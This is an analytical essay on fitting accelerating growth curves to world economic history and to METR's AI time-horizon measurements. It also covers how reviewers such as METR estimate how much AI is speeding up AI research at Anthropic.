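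A reply in the forum discussion of Garfinkel's essay points out that growth does not have to be proportional to population, as it is in Kremer's model, for the economy to head for a singularity. Any B above zero is enough, and the estimate for world product is 0.55. This is true of the equation, but it doesn't answer the objection to the data or show that one smooth equation describes growth better than a few separate jumps. *A note on historical economic growth*, a Cold Takes essay, calls the past data a reasonable but ambiguous fit to accelerating growth. That seems fair, because growth is clearly much faster now than in ancient times, but the data do not show whether it accelerated steadily in between, and a blow-up date depends on that.

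### What a deadline leaves open

The hyperbola fit world population growth well for centuries and correctly implied a break, but it did not show what kind of break would come or when. The growth rate peaked about 60 years before the 1960 formula's singularity and about 80 years before the one Johansen and Sornette calculated.

They interpret the slowdown as the start of the transition. Real singularities, they argue, are always rounded off by friction and by the finite size of the system. A coin spinning on a table wobbles faster and faster as it settles, and in an ideal model the speed would become infinite, but drag stops the coin first. The comparison is reasonable, yet it makes the theory difficult to refute, because acceleration counts as evidence of an approaching singularity and deceleration as evidence that it is near enough to be rounded off. To make a testable forecast, they would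 have had to say in advance how early the slowdown should begin. They describe 80 years as only 4 per cent of their 2,000-year record, but that is a lifetime for anyone who has to prepare for the change.

The fitted curve is equally compatible with all their scenarios for the new regime, which include a severe recession caused by environmental damage, a smooth transition to a sustainable economy, a society that values knowledge above material wealth, and the colonisation of other planets followed by another acceleration.

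Roodman demonstrates the same point with a simulation of an economy that explodes. Roodman then changes the model so that economic activity uses up natural resources, which otherwise renew slowly, and the economy collapses. Output still accelerates, about a thousand years earlier than before, but then resources plummet and output falls to zero. Observers in either economy would see an accelerating rise, and they would have to know about the resources to predict which outcome was coming. Roodman concludes that the infinities may really indicate instability, in either direction.

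Growth can be enormous even if the break comes early, as Ord notes about AI in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions in finite systems to slow growth long before the singularity, but they say nobody knows when this would happen in automated AI research.

With AI, a regime change could start hyperbolic growth as well as end it. Kendiukhov's (2020) *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* adopts Johansen and Sornette's reading for a simple two-phase model. People design AI at first, and its capability grows exponentially. Once AI is as capable as its designers, it takes over the design work, and growth becomes hyperbolic with p = 2. In Kendiukhov's illustration, capability initially doubles every 18 months and people start out 100 times more capable than AI. The first phase then lasts ten years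 and the second 2.2 years. If people started out 1,000 times more capable, the first phase would be five years longer, but the second would be just as long.

The illustration shows a limit of the regime-change reading, although processor speed is a crude measure of capability and a sudden handover is unrealistic. During the first phase the data are perfectly exponential, so a fitted curve would have no singularity and give no deadline, even a year before the handover. Kendiukhov expects AI to start speeding up the work before it matches its designers, in which case some acceleration would appear earlier. An assessor would still need to measure AI's contribution to research directly, because the growth curve might not show it in time.

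### Singularities produced by the measure

Some singularities come from the scale used to measure a quantity and require no dramatic change in the world. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, a standard engineering measure of how long a system works before it makes a mistake. Suppose an AI fails at 10 per cent of its tasks, and the failure rate falls by one percentage point a month.

| Month | Failure rate | Reliability | Average number of tasks per failure |
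|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 90% | 10 |
| 5 | 5% | 95% | 20 |
| 8 | 2% | 98% | 50 |
| 9 | 1% | 99% | 100 |
| 9.9 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 1,000 |
| 10 | 0% | 100% | infinite |

The last column is an exact hyperbola with p = 2, the same growth law as in Kremer's model of population. But there is no feedback here, because the failure rate falls by the same amount every month. At month 10 the AI stops making mistakes on this kind of task. Perfect reliability is rare but not impossible, so in this case the quantity could become infinite on the predicted date.

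Physicists similarly distinguish coordinate singularities, which depend on the system of measurement, from essential ones, which do not. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 equations for a black hole contained a singularity at the event horizon, the black hole's outer boundary. According to Ord, physicists took decades to establish that this singularity was only an effect of the coordinates, while the one at the centre was essential.

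Switching to a logarithmic scale cannot remove a singularity, because the logarithm of a quantity that goes to infinity also goes to infinity. Switching to a percentage can remove it, but this does not prove that the singularity is harmless. That depends on what the infinite value would mean in practice. World population could be converted into a score that approaches 100 as the number of people approaches infinity, but an infinite population would still be impossible because it would need infinite food. An infinite time between failures, however, only requires the failures to stop.

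Ord applies this to a widely used measure of AI progress, the time horizon from the evaluation organisation METR. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50 per cent. Like the time between failures, it could become infinite if AI became reliable enough on the kinds of computer task in the test. Such an AI might still be poor at learning from experience or at original work, and other systems might solve much harder problems with less computing power. Nor would it necessarily improve its successors any faster, because the time horizon measures the length of the tasks an AI can handle, not its speed. A blow-up date fitted to time horizons could therefore be correct even if no takeoff happened on that date.

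## Fitting accelerating curves to AI capability data

Measurements of AI capability cover less than a decade. Singularity dates fitted to world population estimates differed by up to 149 years, even though those estimates cover thousands of years. Most attempts to fit growth curves to AI capability use METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks an AI can complete. Time horizons have grown at least exponentially since 2019, and faster since about 2024. It is much harder to tell whether the growth rate is still rising, as it would in an explosive self-improvement loop.

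### How METR estimates a time horizon

Until the autumn of 2026 METR used a suite of 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and none takes more than 30 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the main steps:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task against the clock, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For 29 per cent of the tasks it had no valid time and used an expert's estimate instead, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.
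2. The AI attempts each task about six to eight times, and an automatic scorer marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the AI's chance of success to the human time t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

4. METR plots the logarithm of h against the model's release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time.

When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50 per cent time horizon. The slope β (not the same as the β in Jones's equation) describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With h at 12 hours and β at 0.6, an AI would succeed at 82 per cent of one-hour tasks and 30 per cent of 48-hour tasks. Its 80 per cent horizon would be about 70 minutes.

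In January 2026 METR described the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace half the time. The AI usually finishes much faster than a person, so a 12-hour horizon does not mean that it can work alone for 12 hours. Its chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

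### Where the series stands

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes in 2023. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours 49 minutes in late 2025, with a 95 per cent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

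The intervals are so wide because the suite had few tasks left that were hard for the models. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), adds much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal also reports that most of the human completion times in the new suite are estimates.

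Small changes to the analysis can change a single horizon substantially. In March 2026 METR recalculated the horizon of Opus 4.6 without the publicly available tasks, and it fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference came from a few machine-learning tasks on which the model did very well. In another check, METR changed every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success. The horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better, because removing the failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper.

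The trend is more robust than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed in several ways for uncertainty in the time humans take to complete the tasks. Horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times always changed by less than 10 per cent, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor does not affect the doubling time. Such an error would not move the blow-up date of a fitted hyperbola either.

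An error that grows with task length is more serious, because it can create false acceleration. METR thinks it has probably overestimated the times for most of its longest tasks, since extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by about 30 per cent, though METR could not rule out anything from zero to 60 per cent. Older models' horizons would change less, so part of the recent upward bend could come from overestimated task times.

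### Comparing rival curves

On a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, exponential growth is a straight line. A super-exponential curve bends upwards, a hyperbola bends upwards until it is vertical at its blow-up date, and a saturating curve flattens towards a ceiling. Over a short period, all of these curves can fit the same data closely, so the comparison depends heavily on how the analyst measures the gaps between each curve and the data.

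A 2025 post on the forum LessWrong fitted a hyperbola to models' time horizons and an exponential to the logarithms of those horizons, then compared the two on the original scale. This gave the hyperbola an advantage, because only the hyperbola had been fitted on that scale. The choice of scale changes which errors count most. Suppose a curve predicts six hours for a model whose horizon is five hours, and eight minutes for one whose horizon is four minutes. On the original scale, the first error is 60 minutes and the second only four, so the newest models, which have the longest horizons, determine the result. On a logarithmic scale, the second error is much larger, because the prediction is double the true value, while the first is only 20% too high.

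A reader refitted the exponential using the same method as for the hyperbola. The exponential then fit better, with a total error of 0.107 against 0.141 for the hyperbola, which reversed the original result. The refitted exponential doubles every 4.5 months. The author checked the reader's objection, agreed and corrected the post.

METR also compared the two curves on models released between early 2019 and March 2025. The exponential fitted much better, with an R² (the share of the variation that a curve accounts for) of 0.98. But most of that period came before the speed-up, so the test provides little evidence about growth since then.

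Growth could still be accelerating, because a curve can be super-exponential without being a hyperbola. The speed-up around 2024 is fairly clear. The essay *METR Time Horizons* puts growth at about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year since. Either a continuously rising growth rate or a single jump to a higher, constant rate could produce this change.

The arrival of reasoning models could explain a single jump in the growth rate. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and other companies soon followed. The essay attributes the faster pace to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from successful attempts, and predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027 as this training takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets. The doubling time of 3.6 months in November 2026 shows no slowdown yet. Still, an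 exponential followed by a faster one would look much like a single accelerating curve, as in Hanson's version of economic history.

### Four curves and one set of data

The most thorough comparison is by the statistician Jonas Moss (2026), who reanalysed METR's results in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* using item-response theory, which exam boards use to estimate students' ability and questions' difficulty at the same time. Each AI has an ability score and each task a difficulty score. Difficulty rises on average with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human, but two tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty, whereas METR's standard model treats them as equally hard.

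Moss then let ability follow four different paths over time. A straight line in ability means exponential growth in the horizon, because ability is on a logarithmic scale. The analysis was Bayesian, so Moss started with prior distributions, which describe what the analyst considers plausible before seeing the data, and updated them with METR's results. The table gives the average predicted dates when the 50 per cent horizon passes one month and 125 years, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

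| Path of ability | Growth of the horizon | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Exponential | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 – Oct 2033) |
| Quadratic | Super-exponential | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 – Mar 2032) |
| Power law | Super-exponential in this fit | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |
| Saturating | Levels off | Almost never | Almost never |

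Moss scored the four curves by how well each predicted individual results left out of the fit. The scores differed by at most about six points, too little to choose between them. Yet the straight line and the quadratic reach the 125-year horizon more than two and a half years apart, and the saturating curve almost never reaches it.

The power law could have curved upward or downward, and the data did not support a downward curve. This is mild evidence against a slowdown, but weaker evidence for acceleration, because the straight line fit about as well.

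Moss also tried a model with a finite-time singularity. The estimated date of the singularity hardly moved from its prior, so the data contained almost no information about it, and the estimate mainly reflected the starting assumption.

The curves probably disagree more than the table shows. Moss treated human times as exact because METR's public data give only one averaged time per task, and concedes that this makes every interval too narrow. A statistician who works with METR replied to the post that only about five of the 30 longest tasks had a measured human time.

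In another reply, METR pointed out that its data go back to 2019 and predicted that the older models would favour a straight line or a slightly bent power law. Moss refitted all four curves to the full series, and the scores moved even closer together, to within about three points. None of the smooth curves fitted the kink well. The earlier data did not help to separate the curves because the question is how the growth rate has changed since the kink.

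Moss also found that an AI is less likely to complete a random task of a given length than one of typical difficulty, because the hardest tasks lower the average more than the easy ones raise it. Accounting for this made Moss's 80 per cent reliability horizons about a tenth as long as METR's. The METR statistician used a similar model and found 80 per cent horizons twice as long as METR's, so the size of the correction is still very uncertain. It matters little for the growth law, though, because dividing all the horizons by ten moves the forecast dates by about a year and does not change the shape of the curve.

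### A ceiling that lasted eleven days

Saturating curves are easier to refute, since a single model above the ceiling is enough. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, to the horizons of 15 leading models up to November 2025. The fitted curve's inflection point, where growth in hours per month peaks, was 6 June 2025. They concluded that a plateau was at least plausible.

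A sigmoid of this kind reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's estimates of 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and 1 hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, the models released on either side of that date. The curve ran close to these points, so its ceiling must have been between three and four hours.

The paper is dated 9 February 2026. METR published its result for Opus 4.6 on 20 February. Even the lower end of that interval, 5.3 hours, is above the ceiling. GPT-6 Astra's working week is at least ten times the ceiling.

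The sigmoid had fitted its original data much more closely than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340. But the comparison favors the sigmoid, repeating the mistake in the LessWrong hyperbola. Ge and colleagues fitted the sigmoid to the horizons themselves, while METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, and both errors were calculated without taking logarithms. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this is unfair and that they had too few models to hold any back for a test.

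The second model from Ge and colleagues multiplies one sigmoid for the basic ability of language models by another for reasoning. They prove that a product of several staggered sigmoids can keep growing at close to an exponential rate until the last one levels off. Steady exponential growth could therefore come from a series of separate breakthroughs, without a self-improvement loop.

The fitted version stayed close to METR's exponential until early July 2026 and then levelled off, but the horizons did not. Ge and colleagues can fairly reply that they predicted a plateau only if there was no other breakthrough. But then the theory gives no forecast unless somebody can say in advance whether a breakthrough is coming.

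METR considers saturating curves a poor fit because it has seen no sign of growth slowing. It also warns that the early part of a saturating curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. That sensitivity may explain why METR's sigmoid fit had an inflection point far in the future, according to Ge and colleagues, while their own fit had one in the past.

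### Why the blow-up date is so sensitive

Suppose the time horizon doubles in four months, and each later doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time of the one before. The doubling times form a geometric series, so the blow-up date in months is

t* = 4 / (1 − fraction)

The fraction also determines the growth exponent p. If each doubling takes 0.92 times as long as the last, the growth rate is multiplied by 1/0.92 each time the horizon doubles. The growth rate is proportional to the horizon raised to the power p − 1, so p is 1 + log₂(1/0.92), or about 1.12.

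The table shows four fractions along smooth curves. The fifth column uses a starting horizon of 40 hours and a working year of 2,000 hours.

| Fraction | p | Growth after 12 months | Growth after 24 months | From 40 hours to 125 years | Blow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.15 | 10.4 times | 415 times | 29 months | 40 months |
| 0.92 | 1.12 | 9.8 times | 230 times | 33 months | 50 months |
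| 0.95 | 1.07 | 9.0 times | 124 times | 38 months | 80 months |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 8.0 times | 64 times | 50 months | never |

Changing the fraction from 0.92 to 0.95 delays the blow-up by two and a half years. The first sign in the data would be a second doubling that took 3.80 months instead of 3.68. That difference is less than four days, while METR needs one or two weeks just to evaluate a model.

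After a year, the 0.90 curve is only 31 per cent above the exponential. METR's intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction, and if METR overestimates the longest tasks, that alone could produce a 31 per cent gap. The curves take 17 months to differ by a factor of two if the fraction is 0.90, and about two years if it is 0.95.

Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes in late 2025. A year of growth at the old seven-month doubling time would raise that to 16 hours, and a constant four-month doubling time would raise it to 39. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 90% as long as the one before, the horizon would reach 50 hours. METR's latest figure is about a working week, or 40 hours, which is good evidence against the old trend. It almost exactly matches the constant four-month doubling time, but it doesn't rule out the accelerating curve,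 because the starting value alone could be wrong by more than a factor of two and METR has since changed its tasks.

The forecast date for a finite threshold is less sensitive to the fraction in the table than the blow-up date is. Depending on the fraction, the blow-up comes after 40 months, after 80 months, or never, while the 125-year horizon arrives after 29 to 50 months. Moss chose that threshold because the AI Futures Project, a group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, associates it in its forecasts with an AI that could automate coding. The group's model has a parameter comparable to the fraction, and its forecasts are similarly sensitive to it.

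Any such fraction needs a careful definition because it can describe either the calendar time or the research progress that a doubling requires. Suppose each doubling needs 5 per cent less progress than the last and also makes research 5 per cent faster. The fraction is then 0.95 measured in progress but 0.95/1.05, or about 0.905, measured in calendar time, and the blow-up comes after 42 months instead of 80. An analyst who estimated 0.905 from release dates and then added a separate speed-up from AI research would count the same acceleration twice.

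### The scale problem

A growth law fitted to time horizons describes AI capability only if equal steps on the horizon scale correspond to equal steps in capability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI has this property. A degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on a thermometer, but nobody has an equivalent unit for capability. If Lewis is right, an exponential fit describes growth in the chosen measure and may not describe growth in the AI's capability.

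Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's data in October 2026, using 26 AIs and all 228 tasks. METR's model assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian instead fitted a flexible curve to the data, and found that difficulty rose steadily over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains and look the same on METR's chart.

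They checked the result by fitting the model to four-fifths of the task families and predicting performance on the rest. Their versions beat the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. The improvement came mainly from AIs in the flat stretch, which had horizons between 2 and 15 minutes and were roughly those of the GPT-4 era.

For curve fitting, the possibility of another flat stretch at longer task lengths matters more than this one. Suppose ability improves by one unit every four months. If each doubling of task length adds one unit of difficulty, the horizon doubles every four months. If doublings beyond a working week added only half a unit, the horizon would start to double every two months, and the chart would show a sharp acceleration even though the AI was improving at the same pace as before. A steep stretch, where each doubling added more difficulty, would look like a plateau.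 Nguyen and Fithian warn that longer tasks may well bring such stretches, and that checks on the straight-line model would not detect them.

They also plotted each AI's ability score directly, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, the scores matched METR's original horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability on these tasks even where it is a poor record of time horizons, so the roughly exponential trend is not simply a product of the flat stretch.

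The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, does not convert capability into human time. It uses item-response theory to combine many benchmarks into one score, so it covers more than software and can still measure progress when a single suite runs out of hard tasks. However, its points don't correspond to any outside quantity, so nobody can say how much work a two-point lead represents. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The order also depends on the subject. GPT-6 Astra leads in mathematics with 170, while Fable 5.1 leads in software engineering by 167 to 164.

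If the index and the logarithm of the time horizon rise together, linear growth in the index corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon, and an upward bend in both the index and the log horizon would be better evidence of acceleration than a bend in one. But converting one into the other is risky. When Mythos Preview appeared, one analyst used its index score to estimate a horizon of 87 hours. METR has since used its longer suite to estimate a horizon about half as long for GPT-6 Astra, a later model.

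The choice of tasks could matter more than the choice of scale. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark extrapolations with data on the work that OpenAI and Google employees give to AI. At 80 per cent reliability, the horizon on real work was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. The extrapolations were 33 and 41 times higher. They relied on the same kind of conversion from Epoch's index, which may explain some of the gap. But Naam also found that OpenAI's horizon on real work grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted, which a constant conversion error would not explain.

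METR also tested models on tasks that require judgement. It asked them to design new evaluations for its own research, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But the best recent models reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A curve fitted to tasks with checkable answers leaves out the choice of what to research, which is part of the self-improvement loop.

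### Must time horizons become infinite?

One argument for super-exponential growth does not depend on curve fitting. Suppose AI eventually succeeds at most tasks of any length that people can do. Its success rate then stays above 50 per cent however long the task, so its time horizon is infinite. An exponential curve is finite at every date, so if AI reaches that level on some date, its horizon must have grown faster than exponentially at some point before then.

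The argument is valid, but it doesn't show when the faster growth begins. At a constant four-month doubling time, a 40-hour horizon would reach 40 working years, a whole career, in less than four years. Growth could stay exponential across all the tasks one person could ever finish and become infinite only after the measure had lost most of its meaning. So the argument gives no reason to fit a hyperbola to today's data.

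The premise also assumes more than it seems to. An infinite horizon would require an AI to succeed more than 50 per cent of the time on tasks of every length. People often fail at long tasks, and METR's human times come only from those who succeeded. If a skilled professional's success rate fell below 50 per cent on long enough projects, an equally reliable AI would have a finite horizon.

In METR's formula, this would happen if the slope β fell to zero, meaning that success no longer depended on task length, while the success rate stayed above one half. Falling slopes would therefore be an early sign. When METR compared several versions of its model, the one with a single slope for all AIs made the best predictions for tasks not used to fit it. That could be just because individual slopes are hard to estimate, but it means there is no good evidence so far that the slopes are heading for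 zero.

And even a real infinity might be only a singularity due to the measure, like perfect reliability.

### A fairer test

Since the curves agree about the past, an assessor has to test them on models that do not exist yet. Much of the flexibility that misled earlier comparisons disappears if the assessor makes the choices before seeing the results:

1. **Fix the rivals.** The list should include an exponential, an exponential with a kink in 2024, a super-exponential curve without a singularity, a hyperbola and a saturating curve. The assessor should also fix the tasks, the rule for which models count as leading, and a single scale for the errors. The logarithm of the horizon is the natural scale, because measurement errors are roughly proportional to the horizon.

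2. **Forecast later models.** Each curve should give a probability distribution for the horizon of the next leading models, and earn a higher score the more probability it gave to the result. Cotra's forecast is a good example of publishing in advance. In January 2026 she gave a median of 24 hours for the end of the year and a one-in-five chance of more than about 40, and the November figure was close to that upper value. Holding back tasks, as METR and Nguyen and Fithian did, tests the success curve but not the growth law. For that, the assessor must hold back the newest models.

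3. **Say how long the test will take.** With errors of a factor of two, curves like those in the worked example need about one and a half to two years to separate. Several models released in the same month help to average out errors in measurement, but they say little about how the growth rate changes over time.

4. **Repeat the fit on another scale.** If the acceleration appears in time horizons but disappears in ability scores or in Epoch's index, the likeliest cause is the relation between task length and difficulty.

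5. **Report the prior's influence.** The assessor should publish the blow-up date implied by the prior alone, next to the date after adding the data, and then repeat both with a different prior. If the two dates barely differ, as in Moss's singularity model, the honest result is that the data do not determine a date.

Longer tasks would shorten the wait, but timing people on them takes a lot of work. METR typically had about four human attempts per task, so timing 30 one-month tasks would take about ten years of skilled work. In the discussion of *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, one commenter estimates that METR had already spent several researcher-years on an incomplete set of human times, and expects the difficulty to grow exponentially with task length. Most jobs that take people more than 16 hours also depend on colleagues and earlier work, so they are hard to turn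 into self-contained tests. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, those of the leading models will pass one month in about seven months, long before anyone could finish timing the tasks one after another.

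## Measuring how much AI is speeding up AI research

Growth curves fitted to time horizons can't show whether the growth comes from AI helping to build better AI or from a company buying more chips, hiring more researchers or finding a better way to train its models. An assessor therefore also has to measure what goes into the research.

The pace multiplier and labour uplift are easy to confuse. The pace multiplier is how many times faster AI capability is improving than in an earlier reference period. Labour uplift is how many times more research work people get done with AI than without it. If AI is causing the faster pace, labour uplift must be larger than the pace multiplier, because progress also depends on computing power.

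### How to attribute an acceleration

Researchers often express capability as effective compute, or training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Suppose both triple every year at a company, so effective compute grows ninefold. If the pace of progress doubled, effective compute would grow 81-fold a year, as much as it used to grow in two years. The company could achieve this without help from AI by increasing its training compute 27-fold a year instead of threefold. If training compute only tripled, software efficiency would have to grow 27-fold a year, three times its old pace.

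Attribution therefore takes several steps:

1. Compare the growth of a capability index in two periods.
2. Subtract the part that comes from faster growth in training compute. The rest is faster software progress.
3. Subtract the part of the software progress that comes from extra staff and extra compute for experiments.
4. Find out whether the remainder comes from AI's help or from a discovery that opened up a new set of easy gains.

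The last step is the hardest because the growth figures look the same in both cases. It requires direct evidence of what AI contributes to the work.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed public attempt to measure this speedup is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. One team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

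The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged overall that the pace of progress had roughly doubled on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised if the pace had increased by a factor near 1.3 or 3.

Other reasonable analyses of the index gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, which would exaggerate the growth since then, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the estimate was about 1.7 before METR added recent internal models.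 Many of the benchmarks are also close to saturation, which makes the newest models the hardest to score.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the current acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for most of it, perhaps about 80 per cent, although other factors probably contributed in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. AI was not yet making highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, but researchers described "signs of life".

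Unlike the 1.9, which is a measurement with a wide margin of error, the 80 per cent is an informed guess by people who saw more than they could publish, so outsiders can't check it. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the redacted material. METR found that much of the redacted evidence allowed more than one plausible interpretation. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion.

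### Anthropic's threshold

Attributing faster progress to AI has practical consequences because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the threshold has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the automation of research, as opposed to more compute or other inputs, must be a plausible cause.

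In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

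In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which Anthropic intends as an early warning. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in its amended filing to sell shares to the public that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

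The interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so it is hard to tell whether the pace has reached the threshold of two. We also have to estimate how much of the increase is due to AI. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of an increase from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7. Anthropic's policy avoids part of this problem because it requires only a plausible attribution and counts expected as well as observed progress.

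### From the pace multiplier to labour uplift

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, uses METR's result to work out how much AI must be helping each researcher. The table shows the steps.

| Quantity | Estimate | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of overall progress | 2 times | METR's estimate is right and AI is the main cause |
| Pace of software progress | 2–3 times | Training compute grows at its old rate |
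| Labour uplift when the faster pace began | 4–9 times | Labour and compute for experiments matter equally, and only labour gets a boost |
| Labour uplift now | about 10 times | Easy gains run out sooner at the faster pace |

The second row uses the same arithmetic as the example of the imaginary company. If software supplied half of the earlier progress, it must now improve three times as fast for the overall pace to double. If it supplied two-thirds, it must improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra extends the range down to two because the speed-up, or AI's share of it, may be smaller than METR thinks.

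The third row comes from a Cobb-Douglas model, in which research output is the product of labour and compute, each raised to a fixed power. When both powers are one-half, quadrupling labour only doubles output, so the required uplift is the square of the speed-up in software.

This step is very sensitive to the weight on labour. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has suggested a weight of 0.55, which would lower the range from 4–9 to about 3.5–7.4. Ho and Whitfill's estimate that labour accounts for only a third of research spending would raise the range to 8–27. If compute and labour are strong enough complements, no labour uplift could make software progress two and a half times as fast. METR's finding, if correct, is therefore some evidence against the most severe compute bottlenecks, unless Anthropic greatly increased its compute for experiments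 at the same time.

The fourth row allows for ideas getting harder to find. Before AI helped much, companies kept up their rate of progress by hiring. Staff at leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year, according to the figures behind Tadepalli's estimate of r. To sustain twice the rate of software progress, total research labour would have to grow at least 5.8-fold a year, so AI's contribution would have to rise at least 2.4-fold a year to make up the difference.

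Cotra's tenfold uplift means that each researcher works ten times as fast, not that each has a team of ten. It is close to informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their uplift from internal models at about 12 times. That agreement adds little evidence, because people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them about 20 per cent slower. METR (2026) considers surveys cheap and useful but warns that people struggle with complicated questions about quantities. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that the staff survey provided little evidence because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

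### Inferring uplift from code output

METR researcher Thomas Kwa approached the question from the other direction in July 2026. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa asked how much more research that would produce if AI helped with nothing except coding. In a Cobb-Douglas model the answer is

U = M^β

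where U is labour uplift, M is the increase in code output and β is the share of working time that researchers spent on coding before AI. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, uplift is 2.83.

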